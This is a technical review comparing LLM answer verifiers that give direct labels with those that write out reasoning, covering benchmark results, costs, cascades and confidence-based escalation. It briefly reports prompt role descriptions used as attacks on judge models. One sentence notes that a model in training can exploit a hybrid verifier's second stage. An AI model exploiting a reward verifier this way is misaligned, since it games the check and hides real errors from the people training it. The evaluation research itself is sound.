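The comparison measures the effect of a whole training method, of which written reasoning is only one part. The labelling version started from Qwen3-4B, and the tool version from a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Before any verifier training, with both models writing out their reasoning, the newer one scored 3.8 points higher on VerifyBench-Hard but only 0.4 points higher on SCI-VerifyBench. The tool version also had a Python interpreter, a unit converter and a stage of reinforcement learning on items chosen for their difficulty. The labelling version had none of these, but it trained on many more labelled examples.

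Feng and colleagues' results can't separate the benefit of writing out steps from the benefit of having a computer calculate them, because they tested removing the initial fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning and the added data, but not the tools. A fair test of written reasoning would train copies of one model on the same items, with one copy giving only a label, another giving short reasoning without tools, and a third giving short reasoning with tools.

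Without writing out steps, the 32-billion-parameter labelling version is 4.6 points more accurate on VerifyBench-Hard than the 4-billion-parameter labelling version, which is about 70% of the tool version's gain. On SCI-VerifyBench, the larger model gains only half a point, while the tool version gains 3.8. Many of the science items depend on exact calculation, and adding parameters seems to help with that much less than giving the model a tool.

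A label from the large model doesn't necessarily take less computation either. The large model has eight times as many parameters, so it needs roughly eight times as much computation to read the same 3,000 tokens. Writing 95 output tokens adds only about 3% to the small model's computation. The large model could still return a single verdict sooner, because it writes only one token and doesn't wait for a tool.

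CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B has higher published scores than SCI-Verifier-8B on both VerifyBench-Hard and SCI-VerifyBench, but no test compares them in the same setup. The gap on SCI-VerifyBench is 3.4 points, and other verifiers' scores on that benchmark changed by more than this when a different team ran them.

### Long reasoning without verifier training

General reasoning models write far more text than these trained verifiers and are usually less accurate. Feng and colleagues tested several Qwen3 models that had not been specifically trained as verifiers.

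| Model | Output tokens | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,157 | 92.6% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 870 | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 927 | 93.7% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 799 | 94.7% | 85.2% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | 1,885 | 94.4% | 87.7% | 82.6% |

The tool version beats all five on every test while using at most about a tenth of the tokens. Even CoSineVerifier-4B, which outputs a single token, beats them on every test except VerifyBench-Hard, where the 235-billion-parameter model scores higher. Among the three original Qwen3 models, the larger ones write less, which fits the prediction that small models need more text for the same task. The 235-billion-parameter model is an exception and writes the most of all.

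Zheng and colleagues also found that long output added little accuracy. An earlier version of the 235-billion-parameter model used 4,601 tokens per verdict on SCI-VerifyBench and scored 75.6%, while xVerify-8B scored 75.2% with one token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 81.2% with 110 tokens. Some of the differences come from the prompt, but they show that a long output does not guarantee a careful comparison. Token counts for commercial models such as GPT-5 and o3 are less certain, because they may not include reasoning that the provider hides from users.

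### Waiting for the verdict

Feng and colleagues timed CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B and several other models on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, using four A800 GPUs. They found that tool calls added no significant delay. The Python programs in the published examples ran in about 0.03 seconds, so most of the time goes to writing the program and the explanation.

At the speeds assumed earlier, which gave 0.1 seconds for a label, a 95-token verdict takes about 1 second, a 491-token verdict from SCI-Verifier-8B about 5 seconds, and a 1,885-token verdict almost 19 seconds. The tool version takes slightly longer than this estimate because it must also process the tool's reply.

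In training runs, the longest output matters more than the average. SCI-Verifier's penalty formula allows outputs of up to 3,072 tokens, which would take about 31 seconds at the assumed speed, six times the average. A lower output limit would shorten the wait, but the developer would then have to choose a verdict for any item on which the verifier runs out of tokens.

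## The same model with and without written reasoning

Two verifiers usually differ in training data and base model as well as output format, so comparing them can't show how much the written reasoning contributes. Running one model in both modes on the same items removes most of these differences, because the weights stay the same.

Testing the same model with and without written reasoning changes more than the output format. The prompt has to differ, because the model must be told whether to give a bare label or an explanation. Some models also need different sampling settings when they reason. Developers may have trained the model in only one mode. If they trained it only to output labels, it may reason badly, and the test would then understate what reasoning could achieve after suitable training.

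At least four teams have published comparisons of this kind, and their results conflict.

### Thirteen small judges

Laddha and colleagues ran the largest comparison, using 13 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families as judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A weaker and a stronger model each answered 32,412 questions, which gave 64,824 responses. Each judge gave two verdicts on every response, one with a limit of 10 output tokens (a "quick verdict") and one with a limit of 8,192.

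The questions come from eight public sets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, GSM-Plus contains altered versions of them, and MATH contains competition problems. Two ARC sets contain multiple-choice science questions. The three "general" sets are also multiple choice. HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, WinoGrande tests identifying which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

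Laddha and colleagues conclude that the best format depends on the subject. Of the 13 judges, 8 were more accurate with quick verdicts on mathematics, and 8 were more accurate with reasoning on the general sets. The table lists the judges in order of size. Its last two columns give the change in accuracy with reasoning, in points, as a simple average over three sets.

| Judge | Quick verdict, all items | With reasoning, all items | Change on math | Change on general sets |
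|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% | +11.1 | +8.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.15% | 65.53% | +29.0 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.92% | 79.91% | +10.9 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.65% | 76.89% | −8.5 | +7.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.76% | 81.77% | +3.7 | −1.9 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 88.22% | 87.61% | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | −2.6 | +11.6 |
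| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45% | 86.62% | −1.5 | +21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.79% | 83.70% | −2.2 | −7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.96% | 87.43% | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.55% | 87.17% | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | −2.6 | +0.9 |

Phi-4 had the most accurate direct labels, but written reasoning lowered its overall accuracy by 2.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.2 points with reasoning. Among the larger judges, the most striking result on a single dataset was Qwen3-4B's on WinoGrande, where reasoning raised accuracy from 71.43% to 94.55%.

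A count of 8 out of 13 is weak evidence by itself, since 13 coin tosses give eight or more heads 29% of the time. The table shows a clearer pattern by model size on math, where all four judges with fewer than 2 billion parameters gained from reasoning, all seven with 3.8 billion or more lost, and the two 3-billion models split. On the general sets, model family seems to matter more than size. Seven of the eight Qwen models gained and the other stayed level, but both Phi-4 models and the two larger Llama models lost.

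Laddha and colleagues argue that the better format depends on the task's structure, not the model's capability. Their math results don't fit this well, because the small judges gained and the large ones lost on the same questions.

The accuracy of a judge's quick verdicts predicts the effect of written reasoning better than the subject does. On math, every judge whose quick verdicts averaged below 90% gained from reasoning, and every judge above 94% lost. On the general sets, the six judges below 75% all gained at least 6.6 points, while the seven above 79% ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of almost 8. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since a judge that is already right 98% of the time can gain at most 2 points.

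### What the judges had to compare

On WinoGrande, the judge's prompt contains the reference answer, which is the letter A or B, so the judge only has to find the letter that the response chose and compare the two. It doesn't have to work out what a pronoun refers to, which is the difficulty Laddha and colleagues use to explain the WinoGrande result. Qwen3-1.7B, less than half the size of Qwen3-4B, reached 85.87% accuracy in its quick verdicts, and Qwen3-8B reached 93.84%. Qwen3-4B's score of 71.43% therefore looks like a fault in how that model handled the one-word prompt, not a limit on what a model of its size can do in one forward pass.

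Qwen2.5-7B had a similar problem. Although the task was only to match two letters, its verdicts without written reasoning were just 60.84% accurate on ARC-Easy, the easier science set. About 85% of the responses to those questions were correct, so accepting every response would have scored about 85%. To score as low as it did, the model must have rejected more than a quarter of the correct responses, even if it accepted every wrong one. With written reasoning, its accuracy rose to 85.94%.

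The math answers were also easier to verify than competition math usually is. When a dataset included a worked solution, the judge received it as the reference. GSM8K and GSM-Plus, whose answers are plain numbers, supply 70% of the math items. On GSM8K, every judge with more than 3 billion parameters scored above 97% without reasoning.

MATH has harder answers, including formulas, but reasoning made little difference there for the strongest judges. Phi-4 scored 92.12% with quick verdicts and 91.89% with reasoning, a difference of 23 verdicts in about 10,000.

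GSM-Plus accounts for about nine tenths of Phi-4's overall drop in accuracy. It makes up a third of all the items, and Phi-4's accuracy on it fell from 96.98% to 90.32%. On the original GSM8K questions, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The arithmetic in the two sets is similar, so something about GSM-Plus's altered questions or their labels probably caused most of the drop.

Laddha and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the errors of Qwen2.5-3B, the judge that lost the most on math. Its new errors were mostly on responses with partly correct working and a wrong final answer. When the judge wrote out its reasoning, it followed the steps in the response and accepted the wrong answer. Both prompts instructed it to look only at the final answer, but a judge that has to write an explanation may still be influenced by the one in the response.

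### Labels from code

In SLMJury, code rather than human annotators labels each response "correct" or "incorrect". The code extracts an answer from the response and compares it with the reference, and a judge's verdict counts as right if it matches the code's label. Numerical answers may differ from the reference by at most one part in a billion. If the reference is 33.3333 and the response rounds it to 33.33, the code marks the response incorrect, and a judge that accepts the rounding after careful reasoning is scored as wrong.

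This works against written reasoning, because a test with labels from code gives no credit for recognizing an equivalent answer that the code missed.

The multiple-choice labels may contain many errors too. On HellaSwag, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% in both modes. On ARC-Easy, all six of their scores fell between 87.2% and 88.1%. Strong models from different families are unlikely to reach the same limit by chance on a letter-matching task. More plausibly, the code mislabelled about a fifth of the HellaSwag responses and about an eighth of the ARC-Easy ones. When the code can't find a clearly stated choice, it falls back on rules such as taking the last A, B, C or D in the text.

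### Changing the prompt reversed the result

The quick prompt requires exactly one word, while the longer one requires an explanation followed by a boxed verdict. The Qwen3 models always output the most likely token in quick mode but sampled with some randomness in reasoning mode, as their developers recommend. The other judges used no randomness in either mode.

In a separate experiment, Laddha and colleagues placed one of six short role descriptions before the judging prompt, such as a strict academic reviewer, a supportive teacher or an evaluator focused on logic. They intended these as attacks on the judge, but all six made Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts more accurate.

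| Judge and role description | Quick verdict | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 87.56% | 87.81% |
| Qwen3-4B, logic evaluator | 89.74% | 87.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 86.79% | 83.70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supportive teacher | 76.59% | 81.26% |

With no role description, Qwen3-4B was slightly more accurate with reasoning, but with the logic description it was 1.8 points more accurate with quick verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B was 3.1 points more accurate with quick verdicts when it had no description, but 4.7 points more accurate with reasoning when it had the teacher description. That description tells the judge to give partial credit, and the model seems to have applied this in its quick verdicts by accepting wrong answers. Phi-4-mini was 0.6 points more accurate with quick verdicts when it had no description, but 0.8 points more accurate with reasoning when the description stressed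 helpfulness.

Reasoning did not always protect against such instructions. The strict reviewer description lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points with reasoning but by only 1.4 points in quick mode, because the model began to raise objections to correct answers when it had more room to write.

### Where the 800-fold saving comes from

Laddha and colleagues estimate a nearly 800-fold saving for quick verdicts, which is the ratio of the two token limits, 8,192 and 10. Most reasoned verdicts are far shorter than the 8,192-token limit. Feng and colleagues measured averages of about 190 tokens for GPT-4o, 350 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 900 to 1,200 for small Qwen3 models.

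The estimate also leaves out the cost of the input. Suppose an output token costs four times as much as an input token and the judge reads 800 tokens, which is plausible because responses in SLMJury were limited to 1,024 tokens. The table compares the cost of several verdict lengths with that of a 10-token verdict.

| Output tokens | Cost in input-token units | Relative to 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
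| 10 | 840 | 1.0 |
| 350 | 2,200 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 4,800 | 5.7 |
| 8,192 | 33,568 | 40 |

Even if every reasoned verdict ran to the limit, it would cost about 40 times as much as a quick one.

### CompassVerifier in both modes

Feng and colleagues ran two sizes of CompassVerifier with and without written reasoning on three human-labeled test sets. They report the average of three runs.

| Verifier and mode | Output tokens | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
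|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-7B, label | 1 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| CompassVerifier-7B, reasoning | 235 | 93.5% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, label | 1 | 96.3% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, reasoning | 213 | 95.9% | 86.5% | 85.5% |

Written reasoning used more than 200 times as many output tokens as direct labels and improved only one of the six scores, by 0.2 points. With 3,000 input tokens, and output tokens again priced at four times input tokens, reasoning would raise the total cost by about 30%.

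On VerifyBench-Hard, written reasoning lowers CompassVerifier's accuracy by 2.6 and 2.4 points at the two sizes, or about 25 verdicts each. If the two modes disagreed on 100 of the 1,000 items, the paired standard error would be about one point, so each loss is probably real. Large models had disagreed on the items in this set, so if written steps helped CompassVerifier anywhere, they should have helped here.

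Zheng and colleagues also saw CompassVerifier lose accuracy when a new prompt switched it from labelling to reasoning. On VerifyBench-Hard, all three sizes of the model dropped by 3.6 to 7.3 points. But the new wording may have caused much of the drop, because Qwen3-30B reasoned under both prompts and lost even more. Feng and colleagues don't give the prompt they used for CompassVerifier's reasoning mode, so a poor prompt could have contributed to their result too.

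### GPT-4o in both modes

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a baseline for xVerify, both with and without a chain of thought. GPT-4o is a much larger general model with no special training for either mode of verification.

| Question type | Test set, label | Test set, reasoning | Generalization set, label | Generalization set, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 96.75% | 97.23% | 95.38% | 94.88% |
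| Math | 95.80% | 95.88% | 94.76% | 94.71% |
| Short answer | 96.20% | 96.63% | 97.49% | 97.42% |
| Classification | 97.43% | 99.38% | 97.98% | 97.52% |
| All | 96.39% | 96.95% | 96.18% | 95.92% |

Written reasoning produced a net gain of 34 correct verdicts out of 6,122 on the test set and a net loss of 17 out of 6,468 on the generalization set, a loss small enough to be chance. Accuracy on math changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on both sets, although written steps should help most there. The largest gain was on classification, where the answer is a category name and requires no calculation.

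Any bias in the labels would favor written reasoning, because the labels began as verdicts GPT-4o gave with written reasoning. Mistakes that the human annotators missed would tend to match GPT-4o's verdicts in that mode.

These are also the only comparisons here with actual dollar costs. Judging the test set cost $13.09 without reasoning and $20.15 with it, an increase of 54%. Each additional correct verdict therefore cost about 21 cents. On the generalization set, verdicts were slightly worse with reasoning, which would also have cost more.

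The increase is modest because GPT-4o processed the same long responses in both modes. This increase is much closer to the ratios calculated from total cost than to SLMJury's ratio of 800.

### SCI-Verifier's comparisons

Zheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Before building SCI-Verifier, they tested models of different sizes on VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard, with and without written reasoning before the final answer. Reasoning made the models more accurate on both benchmarks. The researchers call the gains substantial and attribute them to the many equivalent forms a scientific answer can take, which a verifier may need to examine from several angles.

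Both sets contain only items chosen because models disagreed about them, so the gains would be smaller on ordinary data. This selection can't explain why accuracy rose rather than fell, though, because CompassVerifier lost accuracy on one of the two sets.

They also trained models on the same data with and without written reasoning, so that each model had practised the format it used. The models without reasoning took less compute to run but were considerably less accurate. This is the most direct evidence that a small verifier benefits from learning to write out its steps.

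Even this test may favor reasoning, because it used relatively little training data. Zheng and colleagues had about 14,000 training items, compared with almost 97,000 for CompassVerifier and 43,000 for xVerify. A written explanation gives the model hundreds of tokens to learn from per item, while a label gives it one, so a model trained on labels may need many more items to reach the same accuracy. Reasoning was better at Zheng and colleagues' scale of training, but the gap could narrow with more data.

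Their other results suggest that a little reasoning is enough. Qwen3-30B comes in an "Instruct" version, which writes a fairly short explanation, and a "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering.

| Test set | Instruct, accuracy | Instruct, tokens | Thinking, accuracy | Thinking, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-VerifyBench | 78.2% | 685 | 77.0% | 1,715 |
| VerifierBench | 88.8% | 972 | 90.4% | 2,439 |
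| VerifyBench-Hard | 88.7% | 810 | 88.6% | 2,226 |

The Thinking version used about two and a half times as many tokens as the other version. It was 1.6 points more accurate on VerifierBench, 1.2 points less accurate on SCI-VerifyBench and equally accurate on VerifyBench-Hard. The two versions had different training, so this isn't a strict comparison of one model with and without written reasoning, but the results give little reason to use the extra tokens.

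### Judging without a reference answer

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of judging in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two responses to the same request, and found that reasoning improved their judging.

This is consistent with the results for CompassVerifier and GPT-4o because the tasks differ. Without a reference answer, a judge may have to solve a math problem itself before it can tell which response is right, and written reasoning helps a great deal with solving it.

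Results are less consistent when models rate quality on a scale. Laddha and colleagues compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length before every answer. On conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of much larger models (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.21 for Phi-4. On news summaries, the ratings were compared with human ratings instead, and Phi-4 did slightly better, at 0.52 against 0.48. The conversation test has only 80 questions, so its large gap is less certain than it looks.

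### Why the results conflict

Truncated output explains little of the conflict. In SLMJury, every judge with 3 billion or more parameters gave a readable verdict more than 99.7% of the time in both modes. Only the smallest models often failed to give one, and even Llama-3.2-1B's unreadable verdicts could account for only a few points of its 22-point gain. Truncation can ruin a comparison when models that always reason first have a short output limit. Xuzhao Li and colleagues set a limit of 8 tokens in part of their study, and some verifiers scored zero because they had not reached a verdict by then. Laddha and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving such models out of the comparison.

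Errors in the labels probably affect SLMJury. If they are random, they shrink the difference between the two modes but can't reverse it. With 20% of the labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6. The code's errors aren't random, however, because they count against any judge that recognizes an equivalence the code missed. This may explain some of the losses on math, but not why CompassVerifier lost accuracy with reasoning, since people labelled those test sets.

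The kind of difficulty doesn't by itself determine whether written reasoning or a direct label works better. On VerifyBench-Hard, the most informative case, Zheng and colleagues' models did better with reasoning and CompassVerifier did worse. Laddha and colleagues' distinction between math and common sense doesn't describe the judge's task, which was mostly to match numbers or letters. It is more plausible that reasoning helps with long algebra, which theory and Zheng and colleagues' account of their gains both support. However, GPT-4o gained almost nothing on math, and CompassVerifier gained almost nothing on SCI-VerifyBench, which includes many rearranged formulas.

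Model size could explain the math results in SLMJury, but few of the other results. CompassVerifier lost about as much on VerifyBench-Hard at 7 billion parameters as at 32 billion, and Zheng and colleagues found gains at several sizes.

The accuracy of a model's direct labels fits more of the evidence, since reasoning helped mainly where those labels were poor. General models often label hard items badly. On VerifyBench-Hard, for example, Qwen2.5-7B's labels were only 65.4% accurate before CompassVerifier's training and 88.1% afterwards, so reasoning had much more room to help before the training. GPT-4o was already above 96% on Chen and colleagues' sets. But limited room for improvement can only explain why a model fails to gain accuracy, not why several models lost it.

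Prompts can explain some of the losses. In SLMJury, a few sentences of role description changed which mode was better for three of the five judges tested this way, and Zheng and colleagues saw swings of up to 13 points when they changed the prompt. A difference of two or three points between modes, measured with one prompt for each, could therefore come from the prompts as easily as from the reasoning. None of the four teams tried a range of prompts in both modes and compared the best of each.

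The format used in training is the other likely cause. CompassVerifier's published scores come from its labelling mode, and it did worse when it wrote out its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues' models did better with reasoning when they had been trained to reason. Both results fit the idea that a verifier works best in the format it was trained on, although it is unclear whether CompassVerifier's training included any written reasoning.

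Training on labels also makes the labels more accurate, so these results don't show whether the loss comes from a lack of practice at reasoning or a lack of errors to correct. Briefly training CompassVerifier on written verdicts for the same items could help distinguish the two. If its reasoning then became more accurate than its labels, lack of practice was the main reason for the loss.

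## Systems that use a cheap check first

Written reasoning helped mainly where a model's direct labels were poor, so it makes sense to save it for those items. In a staged system, a cheap check settles the items it can handle and a costlier verifier judges the rest. If the first stage passes on a share s of the items, the costs and accuracies combine as follows:

cost per item = cost of first check + s × cost of second check

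accuracy = (1 − s) × first check's accuracy on the items it keeps + s × second check's accuracy on the items it receives

The second stage can't correct errors on items it doesn't receive, so the first stage needs a reliable way to identify which items it can't settle.

### Rules first, then a small model

Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that starts with a matcher, Math-Verify. The hybrid treats Math-Verify's acceptances as final, because they are much more reliable than its rejections, and uses a small language model to judge the rejected responses again.

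They tested three rule-based matchers on answers by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to questions from four mathematics training sets. Precision was about 99% or higher in every case, but recall varied more. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest set, recall was 78% for a matcher that mostly compares text and 88% for Math-Verify. Math-Verify's recall was 94% or 95% on the other three mathematics sets, but only 47% on a fifth set with questions from fields such as physics and finance.

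The table shows each model's performance alone and as the second stage, averaged over the four mathematics sets with equal weight. Math-Verify alone had 99.5% precision and 92.9% recall.

| Model | Precision, alone | Recall, alone | Precision, after Math-Verify | Recall, after Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 97.5% | 76.1% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% | 92.6% | 99.0% | 95.8% |
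| xVerify-0.5B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| xVerify-3B | 99.3% | 95.2% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| General-verifier (1.5B) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

Adding an untrained small model raised recall by about three points and kept average precision at 98% or above, although precision on Skywork-OR1 fell to 95.4% with the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The trained verifiers xVerify-3B and general-verifier raised recall by five to six points with almost no loss of precision.

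On its own, the DeepSeek model rejected almost a quarter of the correct responses. Huang and colleagues explain that small models can overthink straightforward cases. In the hybrid, Math-Verify accepts most of those cases first, so the model never processes them. A cheap first stage can therefore improve accuracy as well as save money.

The saving depends on how many responses are correct, because the system skips the model call only when the cheap check accepts a response. The published figures imply that very roughly a third of the responses in this test went on to the second stage. If a weaker model had answered only 20% of the questions correctly, at least about 80% of its responses would have gone on to that stage.

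### Scores on the rejected items

Huang and colleagues also scored the second-stage models on only the responses that Math-Verify had rejected. These scores look poor beside ordinary benchmark results.

| Verifier | Output | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 17% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reasoning | 66% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long reasoning | 68% | 49% |
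| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 84% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Long reasoning | 79% | 59% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Label | 79% | 62% |
| xVerify-3B | Label | 90% | 78% |
| General-verifier (1.5B) | Reasoning | 90% | 86% |

Precision is low partly because only about 17% of the rejected responses are correct, a share equal to a random guesser's precision. Out of 1,000 rejected responses, about 170 would be correct and 830 incorrect. General-verifier would accept about 146 of the correct ones and 16 of the incorrect ones, or about 2% of the incorrect ones. On a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the same error rates would give a precision of about 98%.

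Recall is low because Math-Verify has already accepted the correct answers that are easy to match, leaving those in unusual forms. General-verifier's recall is 97% on all responses but 86% on the remaining ones.

General-verifier, which writes out its reasoning, has half as many parameters as xVerify-3B but accepts more of these difficult answers at the same precision. This is consistent with written reasoning helping most on items that rules can't settle, but the two verifiers were also trained on different data. Among the untrained 7-billion-parameter models, long reasoning raised recall and lowered precision. Only the trained verifiers were given the question, so training alone doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

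These tests all use fixed responses. They don't measure how well the hybrid works as a training reward, because a model in training can learn to exploit the hybrid's second stage.

### How AutoVerifier turns errors into code

Code in the hybrid can only settle acceptances. In AutoVerifier, by Zhao and colleagues, code can accept a response, reject it or abstain, and a language model writes the code. The process uses 5,000 labelled examples, drawn partly from the training data of xVerify and general-verifier:

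1. The current verifier judges all the examples, and the system collects the verdicts that disagree with the labels.
2. It groups these errors by type of answer and type of mistake, and drops any group based on a single example.
3. GPT-5.5, a large OpenAI model, writes a "rule card" for each group. The card states when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to abstain. It also lists supporting examples and similar-looking counterexamples.
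4. If ordinary code can apply the rule, GPT-5.5 writes that code. If the rule needs judgment, it becomes guidance in the prompt for the second-stage model, GPT-5.4-Mini.
5. The system runs the new code on the stored examples. It keeps the code only if it handles the supporting examples correctly, gets no counterexample wrong, covers something new and causes no new errors on the full set.
6. After ten rounds, the developers freeze the code and the prompt. The code then judges each new item first, and GPT-5.4-Mini judges the items on which all the code abstains.

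One rule handles case-sensitive identifiers. For example, the reference answer to a question about corn genetics is AaCCRr, and the response is AaCCrr. Code that ignores capitalization would accept this wrong answer. The rule preserves capitalization and rejects a response only when it can extract a complete identifier from both the reference and the response. If the reference identifier appears anywhere in the response, the code abstains.

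Zhao and colleagues showed that the replay step is important by going back to 200 pieces of code that GPT-5.5 had proposed and applying weaker checks. The full checks had accepted 20 of them, with no errors on the stored examples. Without the full replay, the system would have accepted 51 and let in 17 errors. Simple hand-written rules also did badly. Four generic ones, such as exact matching of final answers, settled 502 test items but gave the wrong verdict on 15 that the model would have judged correctly.

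### AutoVerifier's results

Adding the code to the same model and prompt improved accuracy on all four test sets.

| Test set | GPT-5.4-Mini, prompt only | With code first | Items settled by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 96.20% | 96.75% | 26.7% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 90.49% | 92.43% | 38.0% |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 86.80% | 89.92% | 35.9% |
| VerifierBench | 91.66% | 93.11% | 30.6% |
| Average accuracy, or share of all items | 91.29% | 93.05% | 32.1% |

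The average gain is 1.76 points, with 32% fewer model calls. The code settled 2,665 of the 8,295 items. It corrected 149 of the model's errors, and none of its results contradicted a label.

That perfect record is surprising, because some of the 2,665 labels are probably wrong, and correct code should have given different answers in those cases. The code may have handled only very clear cases, or it may reproduce the annotators' conventions, which is partly the purpose of the method. A test set labeled under different conventions would help distinguish these explanations.

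The code also improves a small model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4-Mini with Qwen3-4B and left the code unchanged. Qwen3-4B averaged 89.31% accuracy alone and 91.62% with the code, which is slightly higher than GPT-5.4-Mini's average without it.

GPT-5.4-Mini's verdicts were probably direct labels, but the published details don't rule out reasoning in hidden tokens before each label. Zhao and colleagues give a reasoning setting for GPT-5.5 but not for GPT-5.4-Mini, where they mention only deterministic decoding "when supported". OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* page lists "none" as the default reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* guide, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting, the usual way to make output deterministic, only when reasoning effort is "none".

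The recorded sessions for writing the rules used 6.97 billion tokens, mostly cached input, which Zhao and colleagues price at about $5,100 at GPT-5.5's rates. OpenAI charges $0.75 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4-Mini, so a call with 3,000 input tokens costs a little over a fifth of a cent. If the code avoids 32% of such calls, the savings cover the $5,100 after about seven million items. That is more than the five million verdicts in one of Huang and colleagues' training runs, so for most users the main benefit is accuracy.

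### Escalating when the label is uncertain

Neither system uses the model's own uncertainty to decide which items need written reasoning. When a labelling verifier produces its verdict, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, turn these into a single number:

p(yes) = P(yes tokens) / (P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens))

"Yes tokens" are all the spellings of a positive verdict, such as "YES" and "Yes". The verifier's confidence is the larger of p(yes) and 1 − p(yes). If the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, the system keeps the label. Otherwise the same model writes out its reasoning, or a larger model takes over. The confidence takes no extra computation because it comes from the forward pass that produced the label. CoSineVerifier similarly calls a tool only in some cases, but this behavior comes from training rather than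 an explicit threshold.

In a hypothetical example, a verifier first labels every item directly, then writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each of the 20% it escalates. Reasoning raises accuracy on those items from 60% to 80%.

output tokens per item = 1 + 0.20 × 500 = 101

gain in accuracy = 0.20 × (80 − 60) = 4 points

With 3,000 input tokens and output priced at four times input, the average cost rises from 3,004 units to 3,404 if the model can continue from its stored results. Each additional correct verdict costs 10,000 units, or 25,000 if a second model at the same prices has to read the input again. Reasoning on every item would cost about 50,000 units per additional correct verdict, assuming it left accuracy on the other 80% unchanged.

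The gain depends on how well low confidence identifies the items whose labels are wrong. If labels are 97% accurate on the 80% of items that the system doesn't escalate, and reasoning corrects half the errors on the rest, overall accuracy rises from 89.6% to 93.6%. Escalating a random fifth of the items would use the same number of tokens but raise accuracy by only about one percentage point, assuming reasoning again corrected half the errors.

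The example also assumes that reasoning improves the escalated verdicts. It may not, since Laddha and colleagues found that reasoning made most of the small judges they tested less accurate on mathematics.

### Reliability of label probabilities

Label probabilities can be reliable in two ways. They are well calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so that verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. They rank items well if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Escalating the least confident 20% of verdicts requires only good ranking. Calibration matters if a developer wants to choose a threshold such as 0.9 without testing it first.

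Small models can be badly calibrated. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measured how confident an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was when it judged its own answers to science questions. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 32 to 34 percentage points, depending on the prompt.

Gulati and Wunder tested how well scores rank answers, using three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters that judged their own solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. They assumed a reviewer could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. They compared the label probability with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The probe found more errors in all six tests, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, so the label probability misses some information the model has already computed. But the probe needs labelled training examples and access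 to the model's internals, and it ranked answers less well when they applied it to the other dataset.

In both studies, the models judged answers without a reference answer. Having one removes much of the uncertainty about what the right answer is, but not about whether two forms of that answer are equivalent, so the results may not apply to answer verifiers.

### Tested cascades of judges

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) proposed starting with a cheap judge model and moving to stronger ones when confidence is low. Its confidence thresholds guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people.

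*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system close to the worked example. One 14-billion-parameter model picks the better of two responses with a single token. It keeps that verdict if the chosen label is at least e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as the other, which corresponds to a confidence of at least 99.3%. Otherwise, it writes out its reasoning. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.8% with one token, 81.1% with selective reasoning and 82.9% with reasoning on every item. Selective reasoning gave about 70% of the gain from reasoning on every item.

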